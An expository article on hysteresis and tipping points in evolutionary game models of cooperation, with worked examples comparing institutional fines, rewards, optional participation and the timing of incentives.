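# Hysteresis and tipping points in evolutionary games of cooperation when incentives change

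## How two stable outcomes produce hysteresis

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on its past conditions. For example, a piece of iron stays magnetic after someone takes the magnet away. Cooperation can show hysteresis in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when those with higher payoffs gain followers. Suppose nobody in a population cooperates and an authority begins to reward cooperation, raising the reward a little each year. In many models, nothing changes for a long time, and then nearly everybody starts cooperating when the reward reaches a threshold. If the authority then lowers the reward, cooperation persists below that threshold and collapses only at a second, lower one.

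Each of these two levels is a *tipping point*, a value of a changing condition at which the current outcome stops being stable and the population moves to another. The distance between them determines how much of a fine or subsidy has to remain once cooperation has taken hold, and whether it can ever be removed.

### Payoffs and the replicator equation

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each individual gains by defecting (for example, by skipping a vaccination or overusing a shared pasture), although all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff called the reward, and if both defect, each gets a smaller payoff called the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff. The temptation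 exceeds the reward and the punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

To get from two players to a population, let x be the share of cooperators, from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation), and let people meet at random. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics*, set the reward to 1 and the punishment to 0, which fixes the scale. Write b for the temptation and S for the sucker's payoff. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and so earns x + (1 − x)S on average, while a defector earns xb. The difference between the two is the relative payoff of cooperating:

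g(x) = S + (1 − b − S)x

The *replicator equation* turns this difference into movement. It is the rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. That average is x times the cooperators' payoff plus (1 − x) times the defectors', so a cooperator beats it by (1 − x)g(x), and the rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)

The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so it affects only the speed of change, which is low when one of the two strategies is rare. The sign of g(x) determines the direction.

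Biologists first interpreted the payoffs as offspring, but for people imitation is the better interpretation. Nyborg (2019), in *No Man is an Island*, applies the equation to smokers who occasionally reconsider their habits and choose by how well each habit would serve them at that moment. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, write that the replicator equation is still the most widely used in the field after half a century, but warn that it assumes the game is the only source of differences in reproduction. If cooperators and defectors would reproduce at different rates even in isolation, the difference adds a term to g that is divided by the total number of individuals, so the share of cooperators alone no longer determines what happens next. This matters more for microbes than for people who copy one another.

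An equilibrium is a share x at which dx/dt is zero, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small push. Full defection and full cooperation are always equilibria, because nobody is left from whom to copy the other strategy. Full defection is stable if g(0) is negative, since a few cooperators would then die out, and full cooperation is stable if g(1) is positive, since a few defectors would then die out. Any share in between at which g is zero is also an equilibrium, a mix in which both strategies do equally well. The mix is stable if g falls as x increases through that point. If g rises there, the mix is unstable, because a few extra cooperators make cooperating more attractive and a few extra defectors make it less attractive, so the population moves further from the mix in either case.

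### One incentive, three regimes

The smallest model with hysteresis in it has a straight line for g:

g(x) = δ − c + κx

Here c is the cost of cooperating. The *incentive* δ is an externally set fine, reward or subsidy that raises the payoff of cooperating relative to defecting. A fine of 0.5 on defectors and a reward of 0.5 for cooperators have the same effect on g. The *feedback strength* κ is how much the relative payoff of cooperating rises as the population goes from no cooperators to all cooperators.

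Feedback can come from the task itself. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) describes lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia, that hunt as a team: two attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it toward one or two others that lie in wait. Two lionesses cannot do this, three can, and four do it better, so an animal's effort is worth more when others make theirs. Among people, approval can produce the same kind of feedback. In Nyborg's simplest model, contributors to a common good approve of each other when they meet, so contributing earns more approval the more contributors there are. An institution's fines can also produce feedback if a fixed budget for punishment falls on fewer defectors as cooperation spreads.

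Take κ to be positive. Everything then follows from the two ends of the line, g(0) = δ − c and g(1) = δ − c + κ. When δ is below c − κ, both are negative, cooperators earn less than defectors at every share, and full defection is the only stable outcome. When δ is above c, both are positive and only full cooperation is stable. For δ between c − κ and c, g is negative at the left end and positive at the right, so that both extremes are stable under the same incentive. This is *bistability*. The line crosses zero at

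x* = (c − δ)/κ

and this crossing point is the *threshold share*, the unstable mix that separates populations heading to full cooperation from those heading to full defection. All the starting states that lead to a given stable outcome form its *basin of attraction*. Here the basin of full defection runs from 0 up to x*, and the basin of full cooperation from x* up to 1.

Let c = 1 and κ = 0.6. Bistability then runs from δ = 0.4 to δ = 1. At δ = 0.7 the threshold is 0.3/0.6, or one half, and two populations with identical rules and an identical incentive end at opposite extremes if one starts with 49 per cent cooperators and the other with 51. (The same even split turns up in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), where the unstable mix also lies at one half as long as the temptation to defect is low; at higher temptations full defection remains stable but shares the field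 with a mixed outcome in place of full cooperation.)

### Tracing the loop

Suppose this population starts at full defection with no incentive, and δ rises in steps small and slow enough for the population to settle each time, a *quasi-static* change. Without mutation or newcomers, full defection is an *absorbing state*, which the population cannot leave at any incentive because at x = 0 there are no cooperators to copy. We therefore assume that a few people are always trying the other strategy, by mistake or because they have just arrived.

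Until δ reaches 0.4, cooperators do worse than defectors however many there are. At 0.4 full cooperation becomes stable, but the population is far from that state and stays at zero cooperation. As δ rises further, the threshold share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads falls to about 0.83 at δ = 0.5, to 0.5 at δ = 0.7 and to about 0.17 at δ = 0.9. The basin of attraction around zero shrinks with it, and disappears when the threshold reaches zero at δ = 1. Stray cooperators then do at least as well as the defectors around them, and each new cooperator makes cooperating more rewarding for the next, so the share of cooperators climbs to 1 with no further increase in δ.

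When the incentive δ falls again from 1, the population stays at full cooperation until δ reaches 0.4. At δ = 1, a cooperator among cooperators earns 0.6 more than a defector would, and this advantage shrinks one for one with δ, to 0.3 at δ = 0.7 and 0.1 at δ = 0.5. Meanwhile, the threshold rises towards 1. At δ = 0.4 the advantage is zero, the threshold reaches 1, and cooperation collapses to zero.

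| Incentive δ | Threshold share x* | Share of cooperators, δ rising | Share of cooperators, δ falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | none | 1 | 1 |

Plotted against δ, the two paths enclose a rectangle, the *hysteresis loop*. Its width is c − (c − κ) = κ, here 0.6. The upper tipping point, where cooperation starts, depends only on c because a lone cooperator gets no benefit from feedback. Feedback only lowers the other tipping point, where cooperation collapses.

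The loop narrows a little if there are always a few players using the minority strategy. If they always make up at least 5 per cent of the population, the population jumps as soon as the threshold comes within 5 per cent of the extreme it is near. This happens at δ = 0.97 as δ rises and at 0.43 as it falls, so the loop is about 0.54 wide.

Averaging over many starting points can hide hysteresis. If a researcher fixes δ, starts many populations at random shares between 0 and 1, and reports their average final share, the result is 1 − x*, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as δ goes from 0.4 to 1. The change looks gradual and reversible, but at δ = 0.7, where the average is one half, no population has settled at that share. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013), a study of the prisoner's dilemma on networks, notes that the known earlier results all came from averages of this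 kind, and instead varies the game's parameter quasi-statically. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) uses the same test, sweeping the parameter slowly from low to high and back to look for two different switching points.

### Two kinds of tipping point

In the straight-line model, both jumps happen at the edge of the range of possible shares. As δ changes, the unstable mix moves until it reaches full defection (at δ = c) or full cooperation (at δ = c − κ), and that state stops being stable. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, describe the event at δ = c − κ in terms of payoffs. If the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma falls below the reward, mutual defection remains an equilibrium and two new equilibria appear, mutual cooperation and a mixed one.

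The other kind of tipping point, the *fold*, occurs in the interior, when a stable mix and an unstable mix merge and vanish. A population that had settled at the stable mix then has no stable mix nearby. Harré and colleagues give the simplest form, in which the state behaves like a ball rolling on a landscape whose height at x is x³ + ax. When a is negative, the landscape has one valley, the stable state, and one hill, the unstable one. As a rises to zero, the two merge into a level spot on a slope, and when a is positive, the ball rolls away.

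A fold needs a g that bends, and Pacheco and colleagues supply a game that has one. In a group of N players each cooperator pays c into a common pot. The pot, multiplied by a factor F, goes out in equal parts to everyone, but only if at least M players paid. Their smallest interesting case has three people in a boat of whom two must row. With N = 3 and M = 2, working through the possible partners gives

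g(x) = c[(F/3)(4x − 3x²) − 1]

The bracket 4x − 3x² peaks at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If F is below 2.25, g is therefore negative everywhere and only full defection is stable. At F = 2.25 a mix with two-thirds cooperators appears, and for larger F it splits in two. At F = 2.5 the unstable mix is at about 0.46 and the stable one at about 0.88. At F = 3 the stable mix reaches full cooperation, and it remains there for larger F.

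Run this backwards, with a cooperating population and a falling return F, and the decline looks quite different from the one in the straight-line model. The share of cooperators slips from 1 to 0.88 as F goes from 3 to 2.5, then to 0.67 at 2.25, and only then drops to zero. At an edge the share of cooperators stays at 1 until the jump. (Near either kind of tipping point recovery from small disturbances becomes slower and slower, which is a separate signal.)

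Full defection stays stable however large F becomes, because a lone rower cannot move the boat and g(0) remains −c. The game therefore has a tipping point for collapse but none for recovery. A higher return only lowers the threshold, to about 0.08 at F = 10, so it restores cooperation only if something also moves enough people over the threshold at once. A reward δ for each cooperator, paid whether or not the boat moves, raises g(0) directly and makes full defection unstable once δ exceeds c.

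### When a temporary incentive is enough

Whether the incentive can be removed entirely depends on where the lower tipping point lies. Without the incentive, δ = 0, and full cooperation is stable only if g(1) = κ − c is positive. So cooperation can outlast a temporary incentive only if κ exceeds c, in which case full cooperation was already a stable outcome before the incentive. Such a game is a *coordination game*, in which each player does best to match what most others do, and the population was stuck at the worse of two outcomes. The incentive is needed only to move the population across the threshold.

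If κ is positive but below c, the game without incentives is a strict dilemma. Defecting has a higher payoff at every share of cooperators, regardless of any history of cooperation. Hysteresis still lets an authority maintain cooperation with a smaller incentive than it needed to establish it, but the authority can't remove the incentive entirely. In the worked example, it has to raise the incentive to 1 to establish cooperation and can then keep it at a little over 0.4 for as long as the scheme lasts. If it cuts the incentive below 0.4, cooperation collapses.

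If the feedback is strengthened to κ = 1.2 with c still at 1, the lower tipping point moves to −0.2, so cooperation can persist after the incentive ends. It can still be undone, because at δ = 0 the threshold share of cooperators is c/κ, or 0.83, and a disturbance that turns one cooperator in five into a defector is enough to push the population below it. For cooperation to have the larger basin of attraction after withdrawal, κ must be more than twice c.

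Nyborg's model of contributors has the same condition. Approval equals the feedback strength, a constant K, times the share of contributors. Two self-sustaining outcomes exist only if K is large enough for approval to outweigh the cost of contributing when everyone contributes. If K is smaller, a campaign could increase the number of contributors for a while, but they would gradually stop contributing afterwards.

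*The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, by Nyborg and Rege, models smokers' choice of whether to go outside to smoke. Non-smokers disapprove more strongly of smoke the less used to it they are, so a smoker who stays indoors meets strong disapproval if most smokers go outside and little if few do. In the model, a regulation that covers only some places can move the whole society to the outcome in which every smoker is considerate, even in unregulated places, and this outcome survives the repeal of the regulation. Evidence from Norway supports the predicted shift, since norms changed after the smoking law was amended in 1988, but survival after repeal is a result of the model.

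The classical two-player games can be classified by the same two numbers. Comparing the two formulas for g shows that c is −S and κ is 1 − b − S. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, use *fear* for the disincentive to cooperate when the other player defects (a negative g(0)) and *greed* for the incentive to defect when the other player cooperates (a negative g(1)). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game, in which the temptation is the highest payoff but cooperating against a defector still beats mutual defection, has greed without fear. The stag hunt has fear without greed, the only combination that gives two stable outcomes. The game's name comes from a story of Rousseau's, retold in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one goes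 after a hare, the rest get nothing.

The table applies a rising incentive to four sets of payoffs that Brown and Taddei use as illustrations.

| Game | Temptation b | Sucker's payoff S | c | κ | As δ rises from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | two stable outcomes at once; defection loses stability at 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | two stable outcomes from 0.1 to 0.5 |
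| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | one stable mix, sliding from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Snowdrift game | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | one stable mix, sliding from one half at 0 to full cooperation at 0.5 |

The two prisoner's dilemmas differ only in the size of the temptation, but a changing incentive produces hysteresis in only one of them. When κ is positive, the incentive removes greed before fear, and in between the population plays a stag hunt. When κ is negative, the incentive removes fear before greed, and the population passes through a snowdrift game, where it follows the same path as the incentive rises and falls.

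Not every public good has built-in feedback, either. In the ordinary public goods game, which has no minimum number of contributions, Pacheco and colleagues give the relative payoff of contributing as proportional to F/N − 1, whatever the share of contributors, so κ is zero. Cooperation then appears and disappears at the same incentive, unless something outside the game, such as the way an institution hands out fines, makes cooperating more worthwhile as it spreads.

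Larger groups behave like stag hunts when effort is worthwhile only if enough others join in. Peña and Nöldeke work with a group of six in which taking part is worth 1 if at least four do so and nothing otherwise, while staying out always yields 1/3. A lone participant gets 1/3 less than by staying out, and a participant gets 2/3 more than by staying out when everyone takes part, so c is 1/3 and κ is 1. The threshold is the share of participants, about 0.41, at which the chance that at least three of the five others take part equals 1/3. A reward of slightly more than 1/3, paid once and then withdrawn, would be enough to establish participation permanently.

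Two assumptions in the model matter more than they seem to. The first is that everyone has the same costs and tastes, which is why a population can change together. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* drops this assumption and finds that the same intervention may tip a population, achieve little or provoke a backlash, depending on how social preferences are distributed and what the behaviour costs. The second is that the population is infinitely large. In one example from Pacheco and colleagues, where five members of each group of ten must contribute, the usual threshold appears once the population has about forty members. In a population of twenty, contributing gives the higher payoff only when close to half of the population contributes, and in a population of ten it never does.

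A finite population can also cross its threshold by chance. People make mistakes, choose partly at random, or die and are replaced by newcomers, and over a long enough time a run of such accidents will carry any finite population across. Pacheco and colleagues recall an older result that, in the two-player stag hunt with rare mutation, the population spends almost all its time at the non-cooperative equilibrium. How long cooperation lasts after an incentive ends therefore depends on how long a chance crossing takes, and that time grows quickly with the size of the population and its distance from the threshold.

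## Fines and rewards set by an institution

One source of feedback is an institution that divides a fixed budget for punishment among the defectors. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) analyses these fines and compares them with rewards drawn from a budget of the same size. It completes the mathematics of a model that Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues introduced in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (2012). In this model, fines and rewards have the same two critical values, but only fines produce a hysteresis loop.

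### Payoffs when players share the incentive

Players from a very large population meet in random groups of n. Each player either contributes an amount c to a joint project or keeps it. The project multiplies each contribution by a factor r greater than 1 and divides it among the other members of the group, so contributors get nothing back from their own contribution. If everyone contributes, each player gains (r − 1)c, but a player who withholds saves c whatever the others do. Without an incentive, the relative payoff of cooperating is therefore −c at every share of cooperators.

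The institution then adds an incentive of δ per head, or nδ for the whole group. The defectors in the group split this total equally if it is a fine, and the cooperators do if it is a reward. One person therefore pays or receives between δ, when the whole group shares the amount, and nδ, when that person is the only defector or cooperator.

To find the expected fine, suppose that k of a player's n − 1 partners cooperate. A player who defects is then one of n − k defectors and pays nδ/(n − k). Each partner cooperates with probability x, so the probability of exactly k cooperators is (n − 1 choose k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Multiplying (n − 1 choose k) by n/(n − k) gives (n choose k), so the expected fine is

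δ/(1 − x) × the sum of (n choose k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to n − 1

The sum is the probability that n random players are not all cooperators, which is 1 − xⁿ. Since (1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x) equals 1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹, the relative payoff of cooperating under fines is

g(x) = −c + δ(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹)

For rewards, a cooperator with k cooperating partners receives nδ/(k + 1), and the same steps with the two roles exchanged give

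g(x) = −c + δ(1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹)

Under fines, g rises with x, from δ − c when nobody cooperates to nδ − c when everybody does. Under rewards, it falls with x, from nδ − c to δ − c. In both cases, g is negative for all x when δ < c/n, so defection always wins, and positive for all x when δ > c, so cooperation always wins. Between these values, fines make both full defection and full cooperation stable, while rewards make neither stable.

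### The loop under fines

Both tipping points under fines occur where a defector's fine equals the contribution the defector saves. At δ = c/n, a lone defector pays the whole amount, n × c/n = c. At δ = c, everybody defects and each pays c. Hysteresis arises because a defector among many pays only a fraction of what a lone defector pays.

Sasaki's example has groups of five and a contribution of 1. As δ rises from zero, a population of defectors does not start cooperating until δ reaches 1. If δ then falls, full cooperation survives down to 0.2. At δ = 0.5, cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators, x, is above about 0.52, the solution of 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴ = 2. If half of the population cooperates, a defector expects a fine of 0.97, less than the contribution saved, so defection spreads. If 55 per cent cooperate, the expected fine is about 1.06 and cooperation spreads.

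| Incentive δ | Threshold share under fines | Cooperators under fines, δ rising | Cooperators under fines, δ falling | Cooperators under rewards, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The feedback strength is (n − 1)δ, the difference between the values of g at its two ends. It grows with the incentive and is zero without one, so this kind of institution can never withdraw the fine completely. It can cut the fine to just over a fifth of what it needed at the start, and much further in larger groups. With fifty players per group, the lower tipping point is at 0.02 and the upper one is still at 1. Once everybody cooperates, nobody pays a fine, but the institution must still be able to collect nδ from a single offender.

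Cooperation is also fragile when the fine is barely above the minimum. At δ = 0.25, the threshold share of cooperators in the example is 0.89, so a disturbance that turns one cooperator in eight into a defector leads to full defection. At δ = 0.5, the disturbance would have to turn almost half of them.

### Why rewards produce no loop

In a group of five, a lone cooperator receives the whole reward, 5δ, while five cooperators receive δ each. Because each cooperator's reward is largest when cooperators are rare, the feedback strength is negative, −(n − 1)δ. Once δ exceeds 0.2, a first cooperator does better than the defectors around it, so full defection is no longer stable.

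Cooperation then spreads only until the average reward has shrunk to c, which happens at a cooperator share of 0.48 when δ = 0.5. Above that share, the reward is smaller than the contribution and some people stop cooperating. Below it, the reward is larger than the contribution and more people join. Each value of δ therefore has one stable share of cooperators, and the population follows the same path when δ rises and when it falls, as in the snowdrift game.

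The stable share under rewards always equals 1 minus the threshold share under fines, because the two formulas for g are mirror images. Averages over random starting shares therefore give the same curve for fines and rewards, and the difference between them shows only when δ is slowly raised and lowered.

Whether a fine or a reward achieves more at a given δ depends on the population's history. At δ = 0.5, a reward brings any population to 48 per cent cooperation, whereas a fine preserves full cooperation where it already exists but has no effect among defectors. Sasaki, Chen and colleagues use this difference in *How ‘First Carrot, Then Stick’ Incentives Promote Cooperation*, starting with rewards and switching to fines when the share of cooperators passes a threshold.

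### What makes the loop wider or narrower

The hysteresis loop depends on defectors splitting the fine. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by borrowing the idea of handling time from predator-prey models, since an enforcer who is busy with one offender has less time to catch others. They set the expected fine per defector to nδ/(1 − h + hD), where D is the number of defectors in the group and h, between 0 and 1, represents handling time. Defectors split the fine as before when h = 1, and each pays nδ regardless of D when h = 0. In their numerical runs, the range with two stable outcomes shrank as h fell and vanished at h = 0.

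A lone defector pays nδ whatever h is, so the lower tipping point stays at c/n. When all n players defect, each pays nδ/(1 − h + hn), which puts the upper tipping point at c(1 − h + hn)/n. With five players and c = 1, the upper tipping point falls from 1 at h = 1 to 0.6 at h = 0.5 and 0.2 at h = 0. At h = 0 the institution can fine every defector in full, and the two tipping points coincide, so there is no loop. Starting cooperation when all five players defect still requires the institution to be able to collect 1 from each of them, whatever h is.

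Fining one defector the whole amount as an example has the same effect as splitting the fine among all defectors. Each defector's chance of being singled out falls as the number of defectors grows, so the expected fine is the same. Sasaki and colleagues mention the old navy, where the slowest sailor risked a beating.

In the more common version of the game, contributors also get back a share r/n of their own contribution. Contributing then costs c(1 − r/n), and both tipping points shrink by the same factor, 1 − r/n. With r = 3 and n = 5, they are 0.08 and 0.4, still a factor of five apart.

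Mistakes narrow the loop and can eliminate it. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) models players who choose at random with probability μ and otherwise imitate whoever does better. For groups of four with c = 1 and r = 2, the tipping points without mistakes are δ = 0.125 and δ = 0.5. At μ = 0.01, fines still give two stable outcomes, but solving the paper's equation gives tipping points of about 0.17 and 0.38, so the loop is little more than half as wide. At μ = 0.1, only one outcome remains for every δ. Cooperation still rises sharply, from 50 to 70 per cent as δ goes from 0.267 to 0.273, but it falls back along the same path when δ is reduced. With that many mistakes, rewards gave the highest average payoff at every size of incentive, because there were always defectors for the institution to fine.

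Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, proved that if players switch strategies at a constant rate regardless of payoff, then for any group size, rewards alone give exactly one equilibrium, while fines alone give either one or three. When there are three, two are stable.

### The option to stay out

In the games described so far, everyone has to take part. Sasaki and colleagues add a third strategy, staying out, in which a player neither gains nor loses anything. Players who take part pay an entrance fee σ to the institution, and the project goes ahead only if at least two people in a group join. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) had already explored the idea that voluntary participation can help cooperation, without an institution, in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods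 Games*.

In the running example r is 3 and σ is 0.5. Without fines, a cooperator among cooperators earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, a defector among defectors loses the fee of 0.5, and a person who stays out gets 0. Defectors do better than cooperators in the same group, people who stay out do better than defectors in a group of defectors, and cooperators in a group of cooperators do better than people who stay out. The population therefore cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Almost everyone stays out nearly all the time, except during short bursts of cooperation that defectors soon end.

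Fines break this cycle. Suppose δ is 0.25, just above the lower tipping point. If participation is compulsory, a population of defectors stays that way, because cooperation spreads only if at least 89 per cent of people already cooperate. If people can leave, each defector among defectors loses the fee of 0.5 and a fine of 0.25, so people leave until almost nobody takes part.

Occasionally a few people try taking part again. Most groups are now pairs, and two cooperators who meet earn 1.5 each, so participation grows. A defector who meets a cooperator in a pair pays 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, less than the contribution saved, so defectors still have the advantage. As more people return, the groups fill up, and a lone defector in a full group pays 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, more than the contribution. If almost all of the first to return happen to be cooperators, groups fill before defectors have spread far, and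 the population settles at full cooperation. Otherwise defectors take over, people leave again, and the cycle repeats. Since full cooperation is stable and universal non-participation is not, one of these attempts eventually succeeds.

Sasaki proves that this happens for every fine above c/n, whatever the starting state. The main step is to show that there is at most one equilibrium in which all three strategies coexist, and that it is a saddle point, a state that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. The population therefore cannot settle in such a mix. It reaches full cooperation even where full cooperation would have the smaller basin of attraction in the compulsory game, as it does in the example for fines below about 0.52. By contrast, models in which chance alone moves a population between two stable outcomes typically favour the one with the larger basin.

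The option to leave lowers the upper tipping point of the hysteresis loop to the lower one. Cooperation starts at a fine just above 0.2 instead of at 1, or in general at 1/n of the compulsory level. It still collapses at 0.2, after which people defect and then leave. The option to leave therefore makes cooperation easier to establish but does not let the institution reduce the fine any further afterwards.

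The hysteresis loop closes only if the fine changes slowly enough. Sasaki and colleagues note that the population can swing sharply between the three strategies before cooperation prevails. An institution that raised the fine above 0.2 only briefly before judging the result could easily conclude that the higher fine had failed.

The option to leave the game does little to make rewards more effective. A defector in the mixed population earns 3x − 0.5, which is negative when the share of cooperators, x, is below one sixth. Rewards between 0.2 and about 0.28 sustain only shares below that, so everyone leaves and cooperation disappears. With larger rewards, the population ends in the same stable mix as in the compulsory game. Full cooperation still requires a reward of at least 1.

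### What the escape route depends on

Under fines, the joint project is worth joining only if (r − 1)c exceeds the entrance fee. Otherwise, everybody stays out for good. Staying out must also give a higher payoff than mutual defection, which the entrance fee ensures. The model also needs the occasional random changes of strategy assumed earlier, because without them a population in which everyone stays out would never change.

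Everyone who joins the authority in the model pays the fee, so nobody can benefit from the fines without helping to pay for them, and nobody can use the fines against cooperators. These safeguards are lost if players have to punish each other at their own expense. Sasaki and colleagues compare the authority to the Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, and give contracts, guilds and hired sheriffs as examples of authorities that people join voluntarily. They leave open how such an authority arises.

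The route back to cooperation also depends on non-participants having no effect on the project. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption in a model where the players do the punishing. In public health care, for example, a patient who goes private shortens the queue for everyone else. In one of the paper's cases, cooperators who punish make up 86 per cent of the population in the long run if non-participants have no effect. If each non-participant adds as much to the common pool as a contributor does, defectors take over completely. Defectors benefit from what non-participants add, so leaving no longer gives a higher payoff than defecting, and the population cannot return to cooperation by that route.

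*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) compares a strict and a flexible institutional incentive scheme and reports that the flexible one is open to "opportunistic exit" if the benefit of leaving is high enough.

In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) tested combinations of incentives and exit on 144 people in Brescia, Italy. Participants played in groups of six that changed every round, and each could pay 10 units to give the other five a total of 20. Cooperation declined over the first ten rounds. Each participant then played ten more under one of six sets of rules, which had no incentive, a fine of 5 units or a reward of 5 units, and either did or did not let participants sit out a round.

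| Share of contributors | No incentive | Reward of 5 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must take part | 15% | 32% | 55% |
| Players may sit out | 21% | 49% | 45% |

Fines worked best when people had to take part, and the option to sit out did not improve them. Rewards worked better with that option, the opposite of what Sasaki and colleagues predicted. Participants sat out in 15 per cent of decisions under fines and in at most 2 per cent otherwise.

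These results provide little evidence about the escape route, because the experiment did not reproduce the conditions for it. Each defector paid a fixed fine of 5 units however many others defected, so defecting always left a player 5 units better off than contributing. Full cooperation was therefore not a stable outcome that players could reach by leaving and coming back. Taking part was free, so without a fine, players who sat out did no better than defectors in a group of defectors. Cooperation was still high under a fine too small to make contributing worthwhile, which shows that people respond to more than the payoffs in the model. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that the fine led participants to see the choice as a moral one.

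## Timing, strength and cost of a changing incentive

An authority that knows both tipping points still has to decide how far to raise the incentive above the upper one and how soon to lower it again. A high enough fine can fail if it ends too early, and when a fine rises slowly, it can pass the tipping point long before anyone starts cooperating. These choices also determine what the scheme costs.

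### Holding the incentive long enough

In the basic model with c = 1 and κ = 0.6, cooperation spreads as long as the fine δ exceeds 1 − 0.6x, where x is the share of cooperators. If 1 per cent of the population cooperates at first, the fine has to start at about 1, but it can come down as cooperators become more common. Once half of the population cooperates, a fine just above 0.7 is enough for cooperation to spread to everyone.

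The replicator equation determines how long the higher fine must last. The time for the cooperators' share x to rise from 1 per cent to one half is the integral of 1/[x(1 − x)(δ − 1 + 0.6x)] between those two shares. One unit of time is how long rare cooperators take to multiply by e, about 2.7, when they earn 1 more than defectors. The figures in this subsection and the next are calculations from the basic model, not measurements.

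| Incentive δ | Time until half cooperate | Fines paid until then, per head | Rewards paid until then, per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 45 | 43.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 7.3 | 1.2 |

The last two columns are population averages, in units of the cost of cooperating. They show what defectors pay under a fine and what cooperators receive under a reward of the same size. Stronger incentives cost less in total because rare cooperators multiply at a rate of only δ − 1, so a weak incentive has to run for a long time. The model includes no drawback to severe fines, so any upper limit has to come from outside it, for example from what people can afford to pay. Starting with 0.1 per cent cooperators instead of 1 per cent lengthens the wait by only about 11 time units at δ = 1.2 and 4.6 at δ = 1.5.

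Now suppose the authority sets the fine at 1.2 and loses patience after 15 time units. By then 29 per cent cooperate, up from 1 per cent, and the share is rising faster than ever. The authority lowers the fine to 0.75, where the threshold share is 0.42. Cooperators now earn less than defectors, and about 20 time units later they are back at 1 per cent. Two more time units at 1.2 would have brought the population to one half, safely above the threshold. (At 29 per cent the authority could have lowered the fine a little, to just above 0.83.)

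Lowering the fine as early as possible also slows the remaining rise in cooperation. Starting from one half, the share of cooperators takes about 14 time units to reach 90 per cent at a fine of 0.75, compared with 3.5 at a fine of 1.2. During that time it stays close to the threshold, where a modest disturbance can still reverse the rise.

Recovery also slows down near the tipping point in models where cooperators pay for enforcement. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) studies tax evasion when the enforcement budget is a share of tax revenue. Under a constant policy, the time needed to restore compliance in a society of evaders grows as the inverse square root of the amount by which the budget exceeds the minimum, so cutting this excess to a quarter doubles the time. The budget needed to restore compliance is at most a fixed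 multiple of the budget needed to maintain it, however severe the sanction. Stronger sanctions reduce both budgets, but above a critical strength they also create a second stable outcome, which makes collapse possible.

### Why a gradual rise takes effect late

An authority may prefer to raise the fine little by little, starting from a level δ0 below c and adding ε per time unit. While cooperators are very few, the feedback term κx is negligible and the replicator equation reduces to

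dx/dt ≈ (δ − c)x

The share of cooperators therefore shrinks until δ reaches c and grows afterwards. On the way up to c, the logarithm of x falls by (c − δ0)²/(2ε). Beyond c, it rises by (δ − c)²/(2ε). The gain makes up for the loss when δ − c equals c − δ0, that is, at

δ = 2c − δ0

The fine at which cooperators regain their original share does not depend on ε, the speed at which the fine rises, because a slower rise gives cooperators more time to recover but also more time to decline before the tipping point. If the fine starts at 0.5 and the tipping point is 1, cooperators regain their original share only when the fine reaches 1.5. Cooperation spreads rapidly soon after that, unless the fine is rising so fast that it climbs much further while people are still switching.

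This calculation treats the population as infinitely divisible. If ε is 0.001, the share of cooperators falls by a factor of e¹²⁵ between the start and its lowest point. In any real population, that leaves no cooperators, and a fine of any size has no effect.

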